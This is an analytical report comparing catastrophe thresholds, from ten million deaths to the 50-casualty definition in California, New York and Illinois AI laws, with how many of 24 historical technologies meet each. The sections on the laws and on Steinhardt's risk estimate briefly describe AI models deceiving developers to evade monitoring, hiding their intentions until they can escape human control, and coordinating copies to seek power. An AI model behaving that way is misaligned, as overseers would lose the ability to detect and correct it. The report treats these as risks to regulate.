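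Between 1959 and 1961, the Chinese government took grain from villages that were already starving. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and the state based its quotas on those reports. Most estimates of the death toll range from 15 to 45 million.

None of the 24 technologies was necessary for the famine's death toll to pass ten million, although the government's policy did involve some of them. Officials sent millions of farmers to smelt iron in backyard furnaces, which took labour from the harvest, and trains carried grain away from hungry provinces. But earlier Chinese states had collected grain by barge and cart. In the late 1870s, before the country had a working railway network, a famine in northern China killed some 9 to 13 million people, partly because relief grain could not reach the interior. Railways can worsen a famine when a government uses them to remove food, but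 they more often make relief possible.

Steinhardt counts nine large famines in the first half of the 20th century and only this one in the second half. He thinks better food production and storage are a plausible reason for the drop, but a count of catastrophes leaves out the famines that technology prevented.

#### COVID-19

Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19, which is below the threshold. The pandemic passes it only when measured by excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict. *World Health Statistics 2026*, the annual compilation from the World Health Organization (WHO), gives 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021, enough to pass the threshold in that year alone.

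WHO's estimate has been fairly stable. CIDRAP's *WHO notes 15 million excess deaths over 2 COVID years* reported an earlier figure of about 15 million for 2020 and 2021, and the newer percentages imply about 14 million for the same years. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full or clinics had closed. The virus itself still killed more than ten million people unless these indirect deaths made up over half the total.

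Travellers carried the virus to almost every country within about four months, but influenza had spread in much the same way in 1889, without aircraft. *What we can learn from the dynamics of the 1889 'Russian flu'* places the first cases in Bukhara, in Central Asia, in May of that year. The disease stayed in the region until autumn and reached Moscow and St Petersburg by early November. Trains then carried it across Europe, and steamships took it to the United States in December, to ports in Africa, South America and Japan by January, and to Bombay by March, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. It moved more slowly where there were fewer transport links.

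Without aircraft, COVID-19 would probably have taken a few months longer to spread, and more people would have been vaccinated before they caught it. That would have saved many lives, though perhaps not the 12 million or so needed to bring the toll below ten million. Removing only fast ships, trains or roads would have changed little, because the others would have remained. Under the strict test, therefore, none of these technologies counts as a cause, even though the pandemic could not have spread so quickly if there had been no modern transport at all.

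The origin of the virus could matter more to the count. Much of the published research supports an origin in animals sold at a market in Wuhan. Several intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence, and neither explanation has been conclusively proven. If the virus escaped from a laboratory where researchers had engineered or grown it, biotechnology would be the first of the 24 technologies to kill ten million people in one event by its own failure. If a researcher instead caught a natural virus while collecting samples, the failure would be in fieldwork safety, and it would be harder to blame biotechnology.

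### Slow harms

Some technologies kill a similar number of people every year without causing an event with a specific date. Bostrom and Ćirković recognized that the number of catastrophes depends on "how various misfortunes and chronic conditions are individuated and classified".

A time window does not exclude slow harms such as air pollution. WHO estimates that air pollution contributed to 6.6 million deaths in 2021. That was nearly two-thirds as many deaths as COVID-19 caused that year, the worst of the pandemic. At that rate, air pollution contributes to ten million deaths in about 18 months.

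| Harm | Recent deaths per year | Time to reach ten million | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.6 million (about 2 million at the peak in the 2000s) | About 5 years at the peak | About 44 million |
| Tobacco | More than 7 million | Under 18 months | Over 100 million |
| Air pollution, all sources | 6.6 million | About 18 months | Probably hundreds of millions |
| Road crashes | 1.2 million | Under 9 years | Tens of millions |

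Unlike a slow harm, an event raises deaths above the usual level. Deaths from traffic, smoke and cigarettes are already part of that level, so they would show up as excess mortality only if they suddenly rose. HIV is in between, since it had a clear beginning and a peak but has lasted more than forty years.

#### HIV

About 44 million people have died of AIDS-related illnesses since the epidemic began. The virus passed from chimpanzees to people in central Africa early in the 20th century, probably through hunting. Geneticists reconstructed its family tree and traced its early spread to Kinshasa, then the capital of the Belgian Congo. Railway passengers carried it from there to other cities. Colonial health campaigns that reused needles may also have spread it, and air travel later took it around the world.

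The railway plausibly contributed, but it was perhaps not necessary, because river boats and roads also linked the region. The count already includes the railway under the First World War. Biotechnology has mainly helped prevent deaths, by making tests and treatments possible.

#### Tobacco

People smoked for centuries before smoking became a leading cause of death. A skilled worker could roll about 3,000 cigarettes a day by hand. The machine that James Bonsack patented in 1881 could make more than 100,000, and cigarettes became cheap enough to smoke by the packet. Lung cancer was rare in 1900. Tobacco killed about 100 million people over the following century and now kills more than seven million a year.

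Cigarettes cause these deaths directly and are not on the list, so no listed technology counts under direct attribution. Mass production counts as contributing, because hand-rolling could not have supplied a billion smokers. The case for the factory system is almost as strong, because Bonsack's cigarette-rolling machine came before the list's date for mass production. The domestication of plants is a more remote contributor, since tobacco is a crop.

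#### Smoke from coal and oil

WHO's figure of 6.6 million covers smoke from all sources, including wood and dung burned for cooking. Published estimates of yearly deaths from fossil fuel smoke alone range from about one million to more than eight million, mainly because researchers assume different health effects from the same amount of fine dust.

Death certificates can't confirm these estimates. WHO estimates that 61 million people died in 2023, and that only about 12 million of those deaths came with useful information about the cause. Even a perfect certificate would list a heart attack or stroke, because smoke raises the risk of common diseases. Epidemiologists instead compare death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air, and work out how many deaths cleaner air would have prevented.

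Even the lowest estimate, one million deaths a year, adds up to ten million in a decade. The deaths result from the ordinary use of machines that burn fuel, so they fall under direct attribution. The steam engine counts because of the coal it burned in factories and locomotives, electricity because of smoke from power stations, and the internal combustion engine because of its exhaust. Most coal-fired power stations use steam turbines, so the steam engine and electricity share some of these deaths.

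#### Road crashes

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. At that rate, deaths reach ten million in less than nine years, and the total since the first cars is certainly in the tens of millions. Crash deaths are the slow harm most clearly and directly attributable to a technology, because the vehicle itself kills the victim.

Horses and carts also killed people, so a world without cars would still have had road deaths. But cars are much faster than horses, and nobody suggests that carts killed on this scale.

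### Three counts

The domestication of animals joins the list if deaths are totaled over a century. The Mongol conquests, which depended on horses, killed 20 million people in 73 years on the low estimate. Measles, which probably came from cattle, still killed more than two million people a year around 1980. The three-masted sailing ship also counts for one event because, if the deaths were spread evenly over time, the epidemics in the Americas would have killed about 12 million people in ten years.

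| Way of counting | Time window | Technologies that pass | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution, one event | 10 years | None | 0 of 24 |
| Contributing attribution, one event | 10 years | Three-masted sailing ship, steam engine, railway, iron steamship, mass production | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Accumulated harm | 100 years | The same five, plus domestication of animals, internal combustion engine, electricity, motor vehicle | 9 of 24 (38%) |

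Four of the nine technologies in the last row pass under direct attribution alone: the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle. The direct count for accumulated harm is therefore 17 percent.

All of these counts could reasonably change. A looser reading of the Second World War would add the airplane, the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle to the second row, raising its count from five to eight of 24. Dropping the two weakest cases, mass production and the iron steamship, would instead lower it to three. Iron could also join the last row under direct attribution, since iron weapons probably killed more than ten million people in some centuries.

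The count rises from zero to five largely because of how economists drew up the list. Firearms and explosives directly killed well over ten million people in the Second World War, but neither is among the 24 technologies. Those listed mostly carried people, supplies and germs to places where something else killed people. Four of the five are means of transport or the engine that drove them. Adding gunpowder would raise the number of technologies that directly killed ten million people in one event from zero of 24 to one of 25.

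The jump from five to nine has a different cause. Ten million deaths over a century is 100,000 a year, or one person in 80,000 at today's population. A technology that billions of people use every day can reach that figure while being fairly safe for each user. Road traffic kills about one person in 7,000 each year, a risk most people accept in order to drive. Over a long period, a fixed threshold therefore measures how widely people use a technology as much as how dangerous it is, and wide use is part of what makes a technology general-purpose.

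A fixed threshold also makes old technologies look safer. The last row includes seven of the 14 technologies from the steam engine onwards, but only two of the ten older ones. When people in the Near East began to use iron widely, around 1200 BC, the world probably had fewer than 100 million inhabitants, so ten million deaths would have been more than a tenth of humanity. To pass the threshold then, iron weapons would have had to contribute to a disaster that killed a larger share of the world's population than either world war. Road traffic now kills ten million people every nine years.

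## Fifty deaths or a billion dollars: thresholds in AI laws and company policies

Laws in California, New York and Illinois define an AI incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The casualty threshold is about 200,000 times lower than ten million deaths. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's and Illinois's take effect a year later.

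### The wording of the definitions

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm that meets four conditions:

1. The harm either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages property at a cost above $1 billion.
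2. The developer's work on the model, or use of it, will "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm arises from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

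Summaries often shorten the first condition to 50 deaths, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* does, but an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would also qualify. The second condition can be met when a model contributes materially to deaths, even if something else causes them. However, the law excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from other public sources, which partly tests whether the model made a difference.

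An earlier draft of SB 53 set a higher threshold of harm to more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It regulated "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. It also required a closer causal link, since the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

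New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the act's old definition with California's, almost word for word. Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition.

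OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy for the most serious risks, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the new laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, and notes that the older policy may define catastrophic risk differently. The higher figures may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

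Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its main safety policy in 2023. It described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in version 3.4 since July 8. Anthropic's (2026) notes on the revisions up to May describe thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping to produce novel chemical or biological weapons or doubling the pace of AI progress, and give no death toll. For legislation, however, Anthropic (2026) favours the states' threshold, recommending a definition in line with SB 53 in a June 2026 policy proposal.

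| Document | People | Money | Causal link | One incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Materially contributes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | Materially contributes | Yes |
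| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | None in the definition | Not in the definition |
| Anthropic, policy of 2023 | Thousands dead, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | Direct, and necessary for the harm | Not in the definition |
| Anthropic, proposal of 2026 | In line with SB 53 | In line with SB 53 | In line with SB 53 | In line with SB 53 |

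### Three incidents

Accidents far too small for the earlier counts pass the states' threshold easily.

In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over Henan, in central China, and dropped more than a metre of rain in three days, far more than engineers had designed the Banqiao dam on the Ru River to withstand. The reservoir overflowed and the dam gave way early on August 8. About 60 other dams in the region also failed. The low estimate of 26,000 deaths includes only people who drowned.

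On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The chemical overheated, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas drifted over the city. The first official death toll was 2,259, and campaigners who include later deaths put it as high as 25,000. Union Carbide blamed sabotage and its critics blamed poor maintenance, but nobody disputes that gas from the plant killed the victims. The company settled in 1989 for $470 million, mostly for deaths and injuries, so Bhopal would fall far short of the billion-dollar threshold for property damage.

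On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife after one of them began its take-off without clearance. The crash killed 583 people, and airline records leave almost no doubt about the number.

| Incident | Low estimate of deaths | High estimate of deaths | Low estimate divided by 50 | Share of the low estimate the technology must account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banqiao, 1975 | 26,000 | 240,000 | 520 | 0.2% |
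| Bhopal, 1984 | 2,259 | 25,000 | 45 | 2% |
| Tenerife, 1977 | 583 | 583 | 12 | 9% |

The last column shows why direct attribution is easy at this level. The dams need to have caused only 51 of the 26,000 deaths in Henan, so historians don't have to settle how many of the victims would have drowned in the typhoon anyway. Uncertainty about the death toll matters just as little, because every estimate is many times the threshold.

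Matching the incidents to the list of 24 technologies is harder. Dams and the chemical industry are not on it, though the factory system is a reasonable stand-in for the plant at Bhopal. Only Tenerife has an exact match, the airplane.

The state laws would probably not cover similar accidents if an AI system caused them. Suppose a frontier model ran a chemical plant, opened the wrong valve by mistake and killed 2,000 people. It would not have built a weapon, evaded anyone's control or, on most readings, committed murder or assault. The states set a low threshold for harm, but their fourth condition is narrow. The count below leaves that condition out because it has no equivalent for bronze or railways.

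### How many of the 24 technologies pass

Factories and airplanes pass on the incidents above. Thirteen more technologies have a fairly clear case under direct attribution.

| Technology | Incident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting of ore | Smoke from smelters and steelworks, Meuse Valley, Belgium, 1930 | About 60 |
| Wheel | Broken wheel derails a train, Eschede, Germany, 1998 | 101 |
| Bronze | Egypt's victory over a Libyan army, 1208 BC | About 10,000 |
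| Iron | Battle of Cannae, Italy, 216 BC | About 50,000 or more |
| Three-masted sailing ship | British warships run aground, Isles of Scilly, 1707 | 1,400–2,000 |
| Steam engine | Boilers explode on the steamboat *Sultana*, United States, 1865 | More than 1,100 |
| Railway | Troop train derails, Saint-Michel-de-Maurienne, France, 1917 | About 700 |
| Iron steamship | *Titanic* sinks, 1912 | About 1,500 |
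| Internal combustion engine | Jet engine breaks apart in flight, Iowa, 1989 | 112 |
| Electricity | Power line starts the Camp Fire, California, 2018 | 85 |
| Motor vehicle | Tanker explodes beside a campsite, Los Alfaques, Spain, 1978 | More than 200 |
| Computer | Flight software pushes a Boeing 737 MAX into a dive, Indonesia, 2018 | 189 |
| Biotechnology | Anthrax escapes from a military laboratory, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | At least 64 |

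A few of these depend on broad definitions. Jet engines have to count as internal combustion engines, and biotechnology has to include growing bacteria in bulk as well as altering genes.

Five other technologies are debatable cases. In medieval Europe, bread made from rye infected with a poisonous fungus killed thousands, which might count as a disaster caused by the domestication of plants. Cavalry horses trampled people in battle. In 1874 a Massachusetts dam that stored water to power mills burst and killed 139 people, which might be attributed to the water wheel. One batch of a mass-produced medicine killed about 100 Americans in 1937. The Internet could qualify only through financial damage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion, though part of that was lost business, which may not count as property damage.

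Writing, printing, lean production and nanotechnology have no obvious case of directly causing a disaster. The direct count is therefore 15 to 20 of 24 technologies, or 63 to 83 percent, with a time window of a year. Including disasters to which a technology contributed would add nearly all the rest. Battles have depended on written orders and massacres on printed propaganda, and in 2020 hospitals that kept minimal stocks ran short of masks. Only nanotechnology clearly has no such case, so the contributing count is about 23 of 24, or 96 percent.

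A threshold that most technologies cross cannot identify the dangerous ones. If nuclear weapons were on the list, they would be classified the same as the wheel. Whether a technology crosses the threshold also depends on how many people it gathers in one place. Road crashes kill far more people each year than airliner crashes do, but a single airliner crash often kills more than 50 people and a single road crash rarely does. Older technologies have also had more time to cross the threshold, since one disaster in several thousand years is enough.

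Of the 24 past technologies, 15 meet this threshold, so the Jeffreys formula gives a 62 percent chance that a new general-purpose technology will eventually cause an incident of this size. At this threshold, the record of past technologies is a reason to expect such an incident from AI rather than to doubt it.

### Why lawmakers chose a low threshold

The legislative findings in California and New York explain the purpose of the laws but not the number. Their design offers some clues.

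Officials can usually tell within days whether an incident has killed or badly injured more than 50 people, but historians' estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza still differ by tens of millions. The laws depend on quick answers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and all three require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A reporting rule that applied only after ten million deaths might go unused for decades and then be inadequate for the disaster that triggered it.

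A legal duty also has to apply to someone identifiable. SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings, and the requirement of a single incident makes it easier to trace the harm to one model and so to one developer. Nobody could divide the deaths from air pollution among power companies in that way. But the same requirement means the laws don't cover harms that build up slowly. If a model's bad advice killed one person in each of 60 towns, the deaths would not meet the definition, because they would count as 60 incidents.

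Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's SB 315, said it aims to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Some reporting duties apply when far fewer than 50 people are harmed. A developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

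This approach works best if small disasters come before large ones. Small aircraft accidents and dam failures have usually come before large ones, and engineers learned from them. A model that hid its intentions until it could escape human control might cause a large disaster without any small ones first, which is presumably why the laws treat deception as reportable in itself.

### One word for very different harms

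One objection is that "catastrophic" now covers too much. The definition includes a chemical attack that injures 51 people, a theft of $1.1 billion that injures nobody, and an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people. A 5 percent chance of a catastrophe could refer to any of these, so a company's published assessment of "catastrophic risk" might give the public very little information about the outcomes that worry people most.

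OpenAI gives a version of this objection as its reason for setting a higher threshold. It wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many lesser harms by other means. A safety team that spends time on billion-dollar thefts has less time to work on pandemics.

Supporters of the laws can reply that any legal threshold is a minimum, and that larger disasters of the same kinds pass it too. The legal effect depends on the definition, not on the ordinary meaning of the term. Using the same wording also lets a developer prepare one set of assessments for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared definitions as an emerging common model for state regulation.

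These are good reasons for the number, but not for calling the harm "catastrophic". New York had a better term, "critical harm", but dropped it when it adopted California's definition. American law now uses "catastrophic" both for an incident that injures 51 people and, in the federal act of 2022, for events that set back civilization worldwide. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but that review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

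## The counts side by side and the rates they imply

The table below gives the counts for every threshold. Each cell shows k, the number of the 24 technologies that meet the threshold, followed in brackets by the Jeffreys estimate, (k + 0.5)/25, of the chance that another general-purpose technology will eventually meet it.

| Threshold | Time window | Direct attribution | Contributing attribution |
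|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Any | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) |
| Global collapse | Any | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) |
| Regional collapse | 100 years | 0 (2%) | 2 (10%) |
| A tenth of humanity | 10 years | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) |
| A tenth of humanity | 100 years | 0 (2%) | 1 or 2 (6–10%) |
| Ten million deaths, one event | 10 years | 0 (2%) | 5 (22%) |
| Ten million deaths, accumulated | 100 years | 4 (18%) | 9 (38%) |
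| More than 50 dead or badly injured | 1 year | 15–20 (62–82%) | 23 (94%) |

No listed technology has caused or contributed to human extinction, a global collapse, or the death of a tenth of humanity within ten years. At a threshold of ten million deaths in one event, the estimate is 2 percent if only direct causes count and 22 percent if contributing technologies also count. Counting deaths that accumulate over a century raises the direct estimate from 2 to 18 percent.

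The direct estimates of 2 percent for extinction and 2 percent for ten million deaths cannot both be right. Any technology that kills everyone also kills at least ten million people, so extinction has to be less likely, and almost certainly much less. The formula gives the same estimate for both because it treats each threshold separately and adds an imaginary half catastrophe to the count, whether the threshold is ten million deaths or eight billion.

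Converting the estimate to a yearly rate gives another reason to doubt it. Fourteen of the technologies came into use over the last 250 years or so, about one every 18 years. If each had a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, new technologies would have brought a risk of about 0.11 percent a year, or 1 in 900. Few people would assign a 2 percent risk of extinction to railways or mass production. The record doesn't rule it out, though, because humanity would still have survived all 14 technologies about 75 percent of the time.

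### Nuclear fission as a test

The list of 24 omits nuclear fission. Adding it is a useful test, because most people would agree that the atomic bomb made the world more dangerous, so a good estimate of the danger from technology should rise when fission is included.

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed roughly 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and estimates of its eventual cancer deaths range from 4,000 to about 60,000. Fallout from weapons tests probably killed more, and one high estimate is 2.4 million eventual cancer deaths. The highest of these figures add up to fewer than three million deaths from fission.

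Fission therefore meets none of the thresholds from ten million deaths up, under either kind of attribution. The two bombs added at most 210,000 deaths to a war that killed at least 40 million. Adding fission lengthens the list to 25 without changing the counts at those thresholds, so every estimate there falls. The estimate for extinction drops from 2 to 1.9 percent, and the contributing estimate for ten million deaths in one event drops from 22 to 21 percent. Fission meets only the threshold in the state AI laws, where it raises the direct estimate from 62 to 63 percent.

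In this count, the atomic bomb is evidence that technology is safe, because a disaster that nearly happened counts the same as one that was never possible. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in 1962 between one in three and even, and such a war would almost certainly have killed more than ten million people. If fission counted as a third to a half of a catastrophe, the direct estimate for ten million deaths would rise to between 3.2 and 3.8 percent. Kennedy's odds were a personal judgment and may be much too high, but a one-in-ten chance would still give 2.3 percent, more than the estimate without fission. A fair tally would also have to count near misses for the other 24 technologies, which would be much harder.

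Death tolls may also be the wrong measure of a nuclear war's effects. A comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war that wrecked the nuclear powers could end international cooperation, or lead governments to release other weapons, such as engineered pathogens, while their defences were down.

### Steinhardt's list of disasters

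A list of disasters has an advantage over a list of technologies because it shows how severe each event was and when it happened. Steinhardt compiled the list in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* with a program that collected five Wikipedia lists, covering wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. He divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out genocides because they often happened during wars, whose death tolls already included them.

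The 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity include 51 since 1500, about one a decade. Seventeen of the 85 lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1 percent of humanity. The source's text gives these as five wars, eight famines and four epidemics, but its list has four wars and five epidemics.

Four of the eight famines struck India between 1630 and 1793. None of the eight killed as much as 2 percent of humanity. The five events above that level were the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the An Lushan rebellion in 8th-century China (4.6 percent), the Second World War (3.1 percent) and the 1918 influenza (2.2 percent).

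Eleven of the 17 began after 1500, which is one every 48 years, or about 2 percent a year. This rate is more reliable than one for the whole period because older records are patchier. For disasters that kill at least 10 percent of humanity, Steinhardt puts the rate at 0.2 percent a year, or about a 5 percent chance in the next 25 years. That rate comes from a fitted rule rather than a count, because no event on his list since 1500 killed more than 3.1 percent.

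A yearly rate is a good guide to the future only if it has been fairly steady. He ran two tests on the number of disasters per decade from 1500 to 1900, and neither showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.36 and 0.26). With so few events, though, the tests could easily miss a real trend. The clearest change came after 1950. Five major wars broke out in the first half of the 20th century and one, in Korea, in the second half. He thinks American dominance probably explains the drop and worries that this dominance is fading.

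He also considers whether disaster rates should be measured against economic growth instead of calendar time. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before. If disasters kept pace with economic growth, there should be many more per decade now than in the past, but he sees no sign of that in his data.

### Whether technology caused any of the 17

Steinhardt claims that no past technology caused a catastrophe of this size, and infers from this that being a new technology cannot by itself raise AI's risk far above the base rate.

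The claim holds under direct attribution, where the count is 0 of 24 and the Jeffreys estimate is 2 percent. But his method made this result likely, because a railway can never appear as a cause in lists that sort disasters into wars, famines and epidemics.

Under contributing attribution, the claim fails because the three-masted ship brought smallpox to Mexico. The First World War adds the railway, the steam engine and mass production to the count. He gives the war 20 million deaths, and 1 percent of humanity in 1914 was 18.2 million, so a technology counts if it accounted for about two million of the deaths. The count is therefore at least 4 of 24, and the Jeffreys estimate is at least 18 percent. More technologies might count, because the war barely meets the threshold and removing almost any technology that made it deadlier would have put it below.

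He is more careful later in the same piece, where he writes that technology does not seem to be "a direct culprit in most human catastrophes", and adds that a nuclear war could change this. His advice is to ask whether a new technology resembles the things that have killed people on a large scale. He finds three main groups:

- natural events that are already regional or global in scale
- organisms that copy themselves and that their victims have not adapted to
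- coordinated groups of people who want land, resources or power

He argues that AI resembles the last two because it can copy itself and developers could train many copies to act together. He expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5 percent risk over 25 years. The 10-point figure is his own judgment and does not follow from the list of disasters.

The count of disasters to which technology contributed fits this account better than his remark about technology does, because ships and railways let diseases and armies travel farther. On this view, part of assessing a new technology is asking what it will carry.

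### The rule that frequency falls with severity

Steinhardt found that, among events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity, frequency is inversely proportional to severity, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Disasters that kill at least 2 percent are half as common as those that kill at least 1 percent, and disasters that kill at least 10 percent are a tenth as common. The yearly rate of disasters that kill at least r percent of humanity is 2 percent divided by r.

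The table compares the number of events at each level on his own list with the number the rule predicts, given 17 events in total and 11 since 1500.

| Share of humanity killed | Yearly rate by the rule | All 17 events: predicted | All 17 events: actual | Since 1500: predicted | Since 1500: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 2% | 17 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| At least 2% | 1% | 8.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 2 |
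| At least 3% | 0.7% | 5.7 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| At least 5% | 0.4% | 3.4 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| At least 10% | 0.2% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |

The rule does reasonably well for all 17 events, but its success at 10 percent depends on the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, whose death tolls are among the most doubtful on the list. The Black Death probably killed about a tenth of humanity, not the 27 percent he gives, and the Plague of Justinian probably killed much less than a tenth.

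The rule predicts more severe disasters since 1500 than occurred. Only two of the 11 events killed at least 2 percent, and if the rule were right, a count that low would occur only about 3 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker than the 3 percent figure suggests, because other cut-offs would have given less striking results. No event reached 10 percent, which is unsurprising because the rule predicts only about one since 1500 and would give none about a third of the time.

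One or two events of this size in 2,000 years would mean a rate of 0.05 to 0.1 percent a year, so 0.2 percent looks two to four times too high. The chance of such a disaster in the next 25 years would be between 1 and 2.5 percent, without accounting for anything new about the present.

The rule also fails for smaller disasters. It predicts 0.2 fast disasters a year that kill at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but the recorded rate is 0.08. Steinhardt suggests that either historians missed many smaller disasters or a log-normal curve fits better. The log-normal bends downwards at high severities, so if it is right, the largest disasters are rarer than his rule implies.

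### Extending the rule to extinction

The rule can be applied at any mortality threshold, even 100 percent. At that threshold it gives a rate of 0.02 percent a year, or one extinction every 5,000 years. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the rule implies about 60 extinctions in that time. The chance of surviving that long at that rate is about 1 in 10^26.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a limit on the natural extinction rate:

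1. They assumed a constant yearly rate, μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).
2. They took 200,000 years as a cautious age for the species, although fossils from Morocco suggest about 315,000.
3. They looked for the rates at which survival for that long would have been very unlikely.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" treats a natural extinction rate above 1 in 14,000 a year as almost impossible, because at that rate humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Counting the two million years of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

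| Yearly chance of extinction | Source | How much higher the rule's rate is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | Steinhardt's rule at 100% mortality | – |
| 1 in 14,000 | Limit at near certainty | 3 times |
| 1 in 87,000 | Limit at modest confidence | 17 times |
| 1 in 560,000 | Typical mammal species, on a high estimate | 110 times |
| 1 in 870,000 | Limit from the whole genus *Homo* | 170 times |

Other evidence also suggests that the rule's rate is too high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that human species and their close relatives typically lasted 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. At the rule's rate, a species would last 5,000 years on average. The rule also predicts about 15 disasters that killed at least 97 percent of humanity since the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. Steinhardt lists Toba itself as a 97 percent loss, though newer evidence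 makes that doubtful, and nobody has found another loss of that size.

The test assumes that the risk stayed constant for the 300,000 years, which is a poor description of human history. Steinhardt drew the rule from wars between states and epidemics in crowded societies, and people living in small, scattered bands could have had neither on a global scale. If the rule began to apply only 500 years ago, it predicts 0.1 extinctions since then, which gives humanity about a 90 percent chance of having survived. So the test shows that the rule does not describe all of human history, but not that it is wrong about the present.

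Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also say that their limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so the limits are not evidence against a high estimate for nuclear war. But a high estimate for natural dangers implies that those dangers have grown. For example, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 from natural disease would mean that modern conditions had made disease between 14 and 870 times more dangerous to the species. A defender of the extended rule has to claim an increase of between 3 and 170 times, which is easier to believe of weapons than of famines.

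Extinctions leave no one to record them, but the resulting bias makes little difference here. In the simplest model used for this bias, the strictest limit rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, still well below the rule's rate.

If the rate at 10 percent mortality were right, the natural limit of 1 in 87,000 would require disasters above that level to become almost five times rarer with each doubling of severity, rather than only twice as rare, as the rule has it. One reason to expect a steeper fall in frequency is that a disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of people to infect, unless it can survive for a long time outside the body or in another species. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives this as a reason why new diseases rarely wipe out a species. Hunger also tends to ease as the number of survivors falls. A nuclear winter might not ease in this way, because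 the smoke would stay in the air however many people had died.

### Extrapolating from wars

The argument about war deaths has gone further, because researchers have better data on wars than on most disasters. Stephen Clare had estimated the chance of a war that causes human extinction this century at just under 1 percent. Clare and Martin, in *How bad could a war get?*, re-examined the estimate, which had started from these steps:

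1. Wars that kill at least 1,000 people in battle break out about once every two years, which makes about 39 between 2022 and 2100.
2. Deaths per war follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a war of a given size is proportional to the number of deaths raised to a negative power.
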